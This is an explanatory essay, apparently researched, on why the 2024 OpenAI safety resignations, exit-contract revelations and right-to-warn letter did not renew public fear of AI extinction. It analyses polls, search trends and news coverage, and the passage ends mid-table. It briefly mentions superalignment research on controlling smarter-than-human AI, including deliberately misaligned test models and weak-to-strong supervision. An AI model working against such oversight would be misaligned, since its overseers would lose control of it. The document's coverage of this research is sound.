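# Why the 2024 OpenAI safety departures and the right-to-warn letter did not reignite AI risk concern

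## The 2023 surge of concern and the five warnings of 2024

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control. Researchers had argued about it for years, but few other people took notice until the spring of 2023, when it became front-page news. Politicians soon took it up. Between May and October 2024, five events put the danger back in the news. Safety researchers resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Journalists exposed the contracts that discouraged its former staff from criticising it. Thirteen current and former AI company employees published a letter asking for a "right to warn". California's governor vetoed a safety bill. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the technology and had come to fear it, won a Nobel Prize. None of these events started a surge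 of concern like the one in 2023.

### The surge of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the average number of AI articles per month on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites rose from 132 in the six months before the launch to 842 in the six months after. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more,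 but no longer did, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). On 30 May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton among the signatories, together with the heads of three companies building the technology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

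The idea spread well beyond technology reporters. Time magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover of 12 June. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took part in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, and another campaigner proposed a global "kill switch" for AI to Britain's House of Lords. These examples come from a critic, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argued in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic* that well-funded campaigners had manufactured the whole episode. Weiss-Blatt also quoted Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who agreed that the idea had spread but welcomed it, declaring that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate".

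### OpenAI before the resignations

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, they trusted that structure more than a profit-seeking one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human or superhuman ability. But large models are expensive to train, so in 2019 OpenAI restructured to raise capital, while the nonprofit's board kept control. By late 2023 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and a small board with a duty to "all of humanity" was in charge of a very fast-growing business.

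That arrangement broke down in public on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and gave no examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, was one of those directors. Greg Brockman, the president, quit in protest, and the staff revolted. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever said he regretted his part in the affair. He lost his board seat.

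Without an explanation for the dismissal, people guessed at the reasons. Hetzner (2024) recalled in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that people who follow AI kept asking "What did Ilya see?", and Reuters reported that a secret research project might lie behind the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board, interviewing dozens of people and going through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, according to which the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Outsiders could not check this because they had only the summary. Still, two months before the safety resignations, the official account was that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

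Sutskever also led a research group that matters more to the events of 2024, the superalignment team, which he and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, set up in July 2023. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods depend on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team aimed to solve that problem within four years, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then.

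The superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as capable as a human researcher, and then use huge amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. To trust such a system, they would need AI to help people judge tasks too hard for people alone, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for worrying structures inside the model that might cause it. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that their methods caught them. Other OpenAI staff handled the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, while the superalignment team worked on the more distant danger. Its founding announcement mentioned human extinction as a possible outcome.

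### Five events in five months

- 14 May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and spread its work across the company. Leike wrote a few days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- 23 May 2024: OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements, terms that forbade them to criticise the company. The news site Vox had reported the week before that those who broke them risked losing equity they had already earned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).
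- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, granted that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about such threats.
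- 8 October 2024: Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Just after hearing the news he spoke of the "existential threat" of AI slipping out of control, in a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

Three of the five events fell within three weeks, followed by a gap of nearly four months. The events were also less independent than they look in a list. Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left the company earlier in 2024. Another, Carroll Wainwright, was still an OpenAI researcher when he praised Leike after news of the resignation, but had left by the time he signed the letter three weeks later. Hinton endorsed the letter, and in his Nobel interview he named OpenAI as the sort of company that should not put safety research "on the back burner". A reader in October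 2024 could fairly have concluded that much of the alarm came from one company and a small circle of people around it.

### Attention, concern and salience

Whether a warning "worked" depends on whether one measures attention, concern or salience. Attention is how much the public and the press look at a subject, and researchers track it with news counts, searches or post views. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are. Salience is how high people rank an issue against others, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, points out that salience is relative because people have limited time and mental bandwidth.

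People can be concerned about a risk without considering it their country's most important problem. In a 2023 national poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of respondents agreed with the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They could agree without ranking AI above their other worries. Gallup asks people around the world to name the most important problem their country is facing "currently". In the results reported in Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), a median of 23% across countries named the economy, more than double the share for work, politics or safety. Someone could agree that AI might wipe out humanity and still answer "the economy" to Gallup's question. The word "currently" also makes people less likely to name a danger they expect later.

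Attention to AI can rise for reasons that have little to do with fear. Although the number of AI articles grew more than sixfold after ChatGPT's launch, Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share containing any language of danger rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%. The tone did darken in other ways. In samples of sentences with such language, read by two annotators, the share that presented AI itself as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of that was fraud and abuse, though unspecified threats also doubled. The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so they provide almost no evidence of how that statement affected coverage.

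It also matters which AI issues people have in mind. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a survey study of the German population, measured salience by whether respondents raised any AI issue unprompted. They mentioned jobs most often, and fairness, accountability and transparency hardly at all. More recently, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI was a bigger election issue for American voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Those voters' concerns were largely economic. A rise in the salience of AI is therefore weak evidence that people are worried about the danger Leike or Hinton described.

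An attention spike is a rise in attention that falls back to its earlier level within days or a few weeks. "Sustained wave" is a working definition rather than an established term, and it sets three tests:

- Duration: the rise in attention lasts for months.
- Breadth: it spreads beyond the technology press.
- Political response: governments or legislators act on it, or at least take it up formally.

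The 2023 surge clearly passes all three tests. It lasted from the winter at least into the summer, reached the cover of Time and sites that had barely written about AI before, and brought campaigners into the Senate and the House of Lords.

The political test is the hardest to apply to 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year, but legislators had introduced the bill in February, before Sutskever and Leike resigned, so it cannot count as a response to their warning. Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Lawmakers can evidently act on AI when the public is paying little attention to it, so a fair test has to count only the political action that public attention caused.

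### The question and the competing answers

Two open letters and a resignation raised concern about AI risk in 2023, but five warnings in five months of 2024, several of them from people with inside knowledge, did not. In September 2026, news of another resignation from an AI company did spread. A good explanation of the 2024 result should identify what was different that year.

One explanation is that people saw the resignations as a dispute inside a single company already known for its disputes. Axios thought the departures were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a deeper split. Another explanation is that the insiders asked for protection to speak but did not show the public a visible danger. A more political explanation is that the warnings were defeated, either by an industry that opposed regulation or by advocates who had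 overreached the year before. Attention may also fade on its own when a danger seems distant and other news is pressing, in which case a better-written letter would not have helped much. A final possibility is that the warnings did take effect, but later and outside the headlines.

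## What polls, searches and news counts show about 2024

All of these explanations assume that the five warnings left public attention to AI and worry about it roughly unchanged. That is probably right, but the evidence is patchy. Most of it comes from researchers and pollsters studying AI generally, so the dates and categories they used fit the events of May to October 2024 poorly.

### News counts

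In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted the articles with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal for each year from 2010 to 2024. The count was very low until 2015, climbed to a peak in 2019, dropped, recovered, and then rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch. But yearly totals cannot show a burst of stories in the two weeks after Leike's resignation, and a story about that resignation counts the same as one about a new chatbot.

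The share of coverage that dealt with existential risk would be a better guide. It was tiny before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues also read 208 articles from the year to June 2022, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, which covers both the 2023 surge and the events of 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harms and sort the harms by type.

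Of 16,312 such articles from 27 countries, 7.24% reported existential risks, 50.6% reported societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% reported legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. About 1,180 articles in 34 months therefore reported existential risks, under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues managed to download. European outlets reported these risks somewhat more often (9.0%), and right-leaning outlets did so more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

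These figures are rough. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the human coders across all the categories, and the researchers kept the six types of risk for which it caught at least 70% of the cases. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from collecting almost three-quarters of the articles they wanted. Subscription newspapers, which do much of the reporting on company insiders, are therefore probably underrepresented.

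The choice of category matters even more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted articles from six countries by a different scheme and placed 20.0% of the American articles on AI harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That is almost three times the existential share in their other study, but the category covers everything from chatbots with weak safeguards to human extinction. Within it, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones mostly wrote about catastrophe.

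Both studies report averages over the whole period. An average of 7% is equally consistent with a surge in existential risk stories in May 2024 and with the subject nearly vanishing after the summer of 2023. The news counts therefore confirm that existential risk was a small part of AI coverage, but cannot show whether any of the five events increased its share.

### Searches

Search data show timing much more precisely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Trends, a public tool for comparing search interest, to track three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. They were very low otherwise, and even the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed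 near zero until late August 2025, including throughout the fight over SB 1047.

The third phrase was "AI suicide". Searches for it peaked with news coverage of three deaths. One peak came in October 2024, the month of Hinton's Nobel Prize, after reports about the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. The much larger peak in August 2025, after coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, also temporarily raised searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation".

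Trippenbach and colleagues had a reason to stress the flat trends. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, which came last in their own message test. They concede that search patterns are volatile and a limited proxy for salience.

A Google Trends line near zero can also hide changes in search interest. Google Trends does not give the number of searches but scores each point against the highest point in the comparison, which gets 100. When "AI regulation" is plotted with "AI suicide", the enormous peak of August 2025 sets the scale, so searches for "AI regulation" could have tripled in the week of Newsom's veto without visibly lifting the line. People who had just read about the resignations may also have searched for "OpenAI" or "Jan Leike", and those searches would not be counted under any of the three phrases.

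Search interest can also jump for no obvious reason. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and fell back the next day. The European Commission opened a consultation on its AI Act on 6 June, but the rise had already begun, and a consultation of this kind seems unlikely to have kept searches high for eight weeks. If someone had published a warning on 4 June, the rise could have been mistaken for its effect.

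Plotted on its own, the search term "AI extinction" peaked around the extinction statement of May 2023, so any reaction in 2024 was much smaller. Searches could still have spiked for a few days after Leike's resignation or the right-to-warn letter.

### Repeated polls

Concern is easier to track when pollsters keep the same wording. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most AI surveys capture a single moment and that comparable data over long periods are rare. Three American poll series are useful for 2024.

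The only question here about extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The firm has asked it again since, including in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The table gives the share who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned, along with results for two more general questions from YouGov's surveys, the latest of which is YouGov's *AI* (2026).

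| Poll | People asked | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society | Describe themselves as "concerned" about AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – | – |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | – | – |
| YouGov, 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | 42% | 49% |
| *The five events, May to October 2024* | | | | |
| YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% | 46% |
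| YouGov, 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% | – |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | – | 46% | 47% |

The share of poll respondents who feared extinction from AI was already falling before Sutskever and Leike resigned. It fell between April 2023 and the November 2023 poll, taken three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and had fallen again by March 2024. It slipped from 39% to 36% across the five events and did not start rising until 2025.

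A small lasting rise in concern about AI risk in 2024 is possible, but a return to the 46% of April 2023 is very unlikely. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for each of the two polls, one before the events and one after. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is larger because both can err. It is the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.7 points. The observed fall was three points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of almost nine points to a rise of almost three.

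That calculation covers only sampling error, which can itself be large enough to matter. During the same few days in March 2024, YouGov surveyed a second sample of 1,066 people for *AI and Employment* (2024), and 32% expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 27% in the first sample. The positive share reached 35% in December 2024, so the apparent improvement since March is much smaller when measured from the second sample. The comparison with 2023 is also weaker because YouGov surveyed US adults that year but adult citizens from March 2024 onwards, and the question came third in a three-question poll in April 2023. Some of the early fall may come from those changes.

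Later readings show that the question can detect changes in concern. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the concerned share among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. A question that detected a 19-point change in one political group could have detected a similar one in 2024. This rules out the possibility that the line was flat because the question was insensitive, for instance because most people had made up their minds about the end of the world and gave the same answer every time.

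A national sample could still miss a change of opinion within a small group. In the December 2024 poll, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal about AI. Of these, 49% were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This group was the most likely to have followed the disputes at OpenAI, but it included only about 130 of the 1,110 people polled, too few to show whether the warnings had changed their minds.

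Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the second of the three series, the only one with a reading known to fall between the first event and the last. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, to 52% in the week of 31 July to 6 August 2023. It was 51% on 12–18 August 2024, two months after the right-to-warn letter, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

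Together, the Pew and YouGov polls suggest that general unease about AI rose steeply during the 2023 surge and then stayed at that level for three years, so it did not need reigniting in 2024, while the fear of extinction in particular had weakened. This contrast is tentative because Pew's question is about daily life and covers deepfakes, lost jobs and much else. The YouGov series also begins only after the pause letter, so it cannot show how far the fear of extinction had risen by then.

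Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the third series, an annual survey run with Bentley University. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup describes this as two years of improving attitudes, followed by a cooling. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The five warnings came while attitudes among adults as a whole were improving, which suggests that the warnings did not frighten many people. But because the survey is annual, it cannot separate the effect of a resignation from that of anything else that happened in the same twelve months.

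Americans were also using AI more in 2024. YouGov found that the share who ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March to 59% in December. Regular users are more optimistic about the technology. In March 2025, 56% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 19% of everyone else. Perhaps optimistic people simply use AI more. But if using it also makes people less worried, growing use would have lowered concern in 2024, and the warnings may have kept it slightly higher than it would otherwise have been. The polls do not show whether the warnings had no effect or had one that growing familiarity cancelled out.

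### What the wording does

These comparisons need similarly worded questions, because small differences in wording can change the answer more than any event has. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023), a short item on a local radio station's site that deserves some caution, reports that in an August 2023 YouGov poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three months later, only 43% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern is unlikely to have fallen 30 points in that time, and people can easily agree that something "could someday" be a threat without worrying about it.

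Offering a middle option makes a similar difference. In March 2026 Quinnipiac (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, and 34% expected more good than harm. In Gallup's poll that year, 39% chose "more harm than good", but respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Part of the gap also comes from the subject of the questions, since Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup about society in general.

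When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, close to the 43% who said in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI doing so.

Even YouGov's extinction question is ambiguous. "How concerned are you about the possibility" can mean "how likely do you think this is?" or "how bad would it be?", and someone who puts the odds at one in a million might reasonably answer "very concerned" to the second. This makes it harder to tell how many Americans expect extinction, but it matters less for comparisons over time, as long as people keep interpreting the question the same way. The gap between the 70% who agreed with the extinction statement in 2023 and the 36% in late 2024 is not evidence of a collapse, because the two polls asked different questions.

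### Where AI ranked among other problems

Salience is the hardest of the three to measure for 2024. The closest good ranking is from June 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The survey took place eight months after the last of the five events, and YouGov's figures suggest that Americans were more worried about AI by then than at the end of 2024. AI therefore probably did not rank higher in 2024, though this is an inference from later data.

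When YouGov followed up its extinction question in April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did, even though the surge in attention to AI was at its height.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that surveys before the June 2025 one had also found fairly low salience for AI's risks to society, even though around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI.

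### How much of the premise holds

The best-supported finding is that the warnings did not bring a lasting rise in concern. YouGov and Pew got the same result with different panels and questions, and answers to both questions have changed substantially at other times. The polls could have missed a rise that came and went within the summer, since YouGov's are more than eight months apart. Pew's single reading, in August 2024, came before the veto of SB 1047 and Hinton's Nobel Prize. All three series also use American data, which are better suited to measuring the response to the resignations and the bill than to the prize, which the press worldwide could cover.

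AI very likely stayed low on people's lists of problems in 2024, though there is no ranking from that year to confirm it. The evidence about attention is weaker. Search data show no sustained rise, and one on the scale of 2023 would have been visible, but the news studies are too coarse to show whether coverage of existential risk rose, fell or held steady from month to month.

The word "reignite" fits the polls poorly. About half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and about half still were in August 2024. Any explanation has to account for both this steady concern and a fear of extinction that had begun to fade months before anyone resigned.

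## The view that the resignations were heard as one company's internal dispute

Perhaps the polls stayed flat because most people never heard a warning about AI. On this view, in May 2024 they heard about a troubled company that had lost its chief scientist, mistreated its departing staff and fallen out with a film star. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, made a version of this argument, writing that by the time Sutskever and Leike resigned, much of the public took the earlier fight over Altman's job for "an internal corporate story rather than a societal one". Pollsters in 2024 asked about AI in general, not about the resignations, so the case for this view rests on the order of events and on how journalists wrote about them.

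### Ten days in May

On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold a spoken conversation. The next day Sutskever, the director who had told Altman of his dismissal in November 2023, announced his departure. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return. He gave no warning in his farewell message, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ...". Leike's message, hours later, was only "I resigned."

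For three days outsiders guessed at why Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, listed the main guesses: OpenAI had forced them out, the resignations were delayed fallout from the November fight, or the two were protesting against a secret and dangerous project. Only the last would have alarmed the public, and Leike's explanation on Friday 17 May did not support it.

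In a thread on X, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, and he doubted that it was on course to solve the problems involved. His phrase "shiny products" made the headlines. Just before it, he had made the broader statement that building machines smarter than people is "an inherently dangerous endeavor". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted at length his closing appeal to OpenAI's employees, in which he asked them to change the company's culture and told them, "I am counting on you."

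News that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, which still had about 25 people, came out the same day.

Altman and Brockman replied on Saturday, thanking Leike and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Axios reported that they said they would delay releasing a model if it had not yet met their safety standard. Kahn described their approach as putting much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This was a fair answer to the charge of rushing products to market, but a weaker one to Leike's other worry, that nobody yet knew how to control systems smarter than people.

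Kahn's 21 May article was about OpenAI's main public commitment to that problem, the pledge of 20% of its computing power over four years. Six people familiar with the superalignment team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" capacity. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

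The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of it in the fourth. The New Yorker reported in 2026, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share fits the early years of the slowest schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not break the pledge until it dissolved the team.

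The team's shortage of computing power also became a story about office politics. Five of Kahn's sources said it had worsened after the November fight, and that without Sutskever the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. By the five sources' account, the shortage was largely a consequence of a feud. The other account should worry people outside the company more, because it would mean OpenAI neglected the control of superhuman AI even while Sutskever was still in favour.

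### The exit agreements

Piper's first article came out on the same Friday as Leike's thread and suggested that pay was one reason so few former employees were talking. OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, often gave staff most of their expected earnings as equity, a stake in the company. Equity "vests" on a schedule, and employees assume that vested equity is theirs, like salary they have already received. But OpenAI was a private company, so they could not sell their stakes on the stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

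In a second article, on 22 May, Vox published documents showing the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. Incorporation papers for the holding company that handled the equity gave them 60 days to sign a general release or lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past grievances, but OpenAI's also prohibited them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

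In practice people often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

Most people gave in and signed. One who did not sign consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. That would have left him with a stake, perhaps worth millions of dollars, that he could not sell. The incorporation papers allowed OpenAI to decide who could join a tender offer and to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity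 was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy clause also affected public debate, because former employees who signed could not mention the agreement, and outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed such agreements. Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and said that this had meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money.

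OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that he had not known about the provision and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before.

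The documents of 22 May made that apology harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023, and Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. The next day the company wrote to its former employees, promising never to cancel their vested equity. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

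### How the story got an ending

The argument that all this kept a safety warning from spreading has four steps:

1. Journalists presented the events of May mainly as a conflict about personalities, trust and contracts.
2. A company can settle a grievance about contracts by apologising and changing them.
3. OpenAI did both within six days of Piper's first article, so the story had an ending.
4. The safety question had no such ending, but without a fresh development there was little for journalists to report, and public attention moved on.

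The release did not fully settle the contract dispute. It did not cover everyone, and Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let people who refused to sign, or who criticised the company, take part in tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that the company did not expect this to change. Early on, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed just five people who had publicly reported their release. One former employee explained in a reply why others might be keeping quiet. The release email had freed him to criticise OpenAI, but he thought he was still barred from mentioning that the agreement existed, so he wrote back to ask for permission.

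Other pressures to keep quiet had nothing to do with the clause and remained after 23 May. A former OpenAI employee now at METR, which evaluates AI models, replied to the same post that fear of losing money had never affected any decision about what to say. The former employee saw bigger obstacles in ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything an employee sees inside a company, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts.

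But a news story can end before everything is resolved. A reader who had followed the exit agreements in the press could reasonably have thought that a company had behaved badly, got caught, apologised and put things right. The agreements later reached Congress and regulators, but that was a smaller story. OpenAI could address the exit agreements with its release email of 23 May, but it had no similar remedy for Leike's complaint, because it did not yet know how to control superhuman AI.

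People who concluded that OpenAI was careless could also favor a more careful company, without concluding that the whole technology was dangerous. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reminded readers that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic because of their concerns about safety.

### The Johansson dispute

A dispute over one of ChatGPT's voices, which did not involve danger to the public, took up much of the same week. After the GPT-4o presentation, many people thought the voice, "Sky", sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the presentation. On Monday 20 May, Johansson said in a statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had asked again shortly before the presentation.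 Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* quoted her recollection of Altman's reasoning, that her voice "would be comforting to people". OpenAI denied copying her and said it had paid another professional actress, whose name it could not disclose.

The dispute quickly drew more attention than the end of the superalignment team. Monday's episode of Ride Home Media's *Techmeme Ride Home*, a 15-minute daily technology news podcast, was titled "That GPT Voice Is NOT Scar-Jo". Its description listed the voice item first, then the question of what it meant that the whole superalignment team might have gone. On Tuesday, the day Kahn reported on the broken computing pledge, the description listed "only 2 stories today": a Microsoft event and Johansson.

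Journalists who cared about safety also linked the stories. Kahn gave Johansson a long paragraph in an article about computing power for safety research, because both matters raised doubts about whether OpenAI's public statements were true. Goldman put the voice, the exit agreements and the computing pledge in one "laundry list of PR problems" for Altman. The link is sensible, since outsiders had to rely on the company's word about safety too. But it makes Altman's honesty the subject, and a reader can have a firm opinion about that without thinking about superhuman AI.

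Scarlett Johansson is famous, so a claim that any large company had imitated her voice against her wishes would have been news. The dispute shows that journalists and their audiences were very interested in OpenAI and Altman that week, but it does not show that the safety warning would have spread if she had agreed to record the voice.

### What the headlines led with

If the resignations came across as company news, this should be visible at the top of the articles, which is as far as many people read. Nine articles from seven outlets, all from the days after the resignations, allow a rough check. They include reports by Piper, Kahn, Goldman, Axios and Bloomberg, an Associated Press report that ran as Manila Bulletin's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* (2024), Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, and Business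 Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024).

In the table, an article counts as mentioning danger to the public if its headline or first paragraph refers to harm AI might do to people, or calls AI dangerous. It counts as company conflict if its headline or first paragraph is about pressure on Altman or other leaders, equity and contracts, or ill feeling among staff.

| Article | Subject of the headline and first paragraph | Danger to the public | Company conflict |
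|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and Kahn | Leike resigns, saying OpenAI put products before safety | No | No |
| Piper | ChatGPT can talk but former employees cannot | No | Yes |
| Manila Bulletin | Former leader says safety took a back seat | No | No |
| Fast Company Middle East | Leike has "harsh words for his former employer" | No | Yes |
| Axios | Exits force OpenAI's leaders to give reassurances | No | Yes |
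| Kahn | OpenAI broke its pledge on "the most dangerous kind of AI" | Yes | No |
| Business Insider | OpenAI pressured departing staff over equity | No | Yes |
| Bloomberg | OpenAI releases former staff from exit terms | No | Yes |
| Goldman | A once united company has fallen into disorder | No | Yes |

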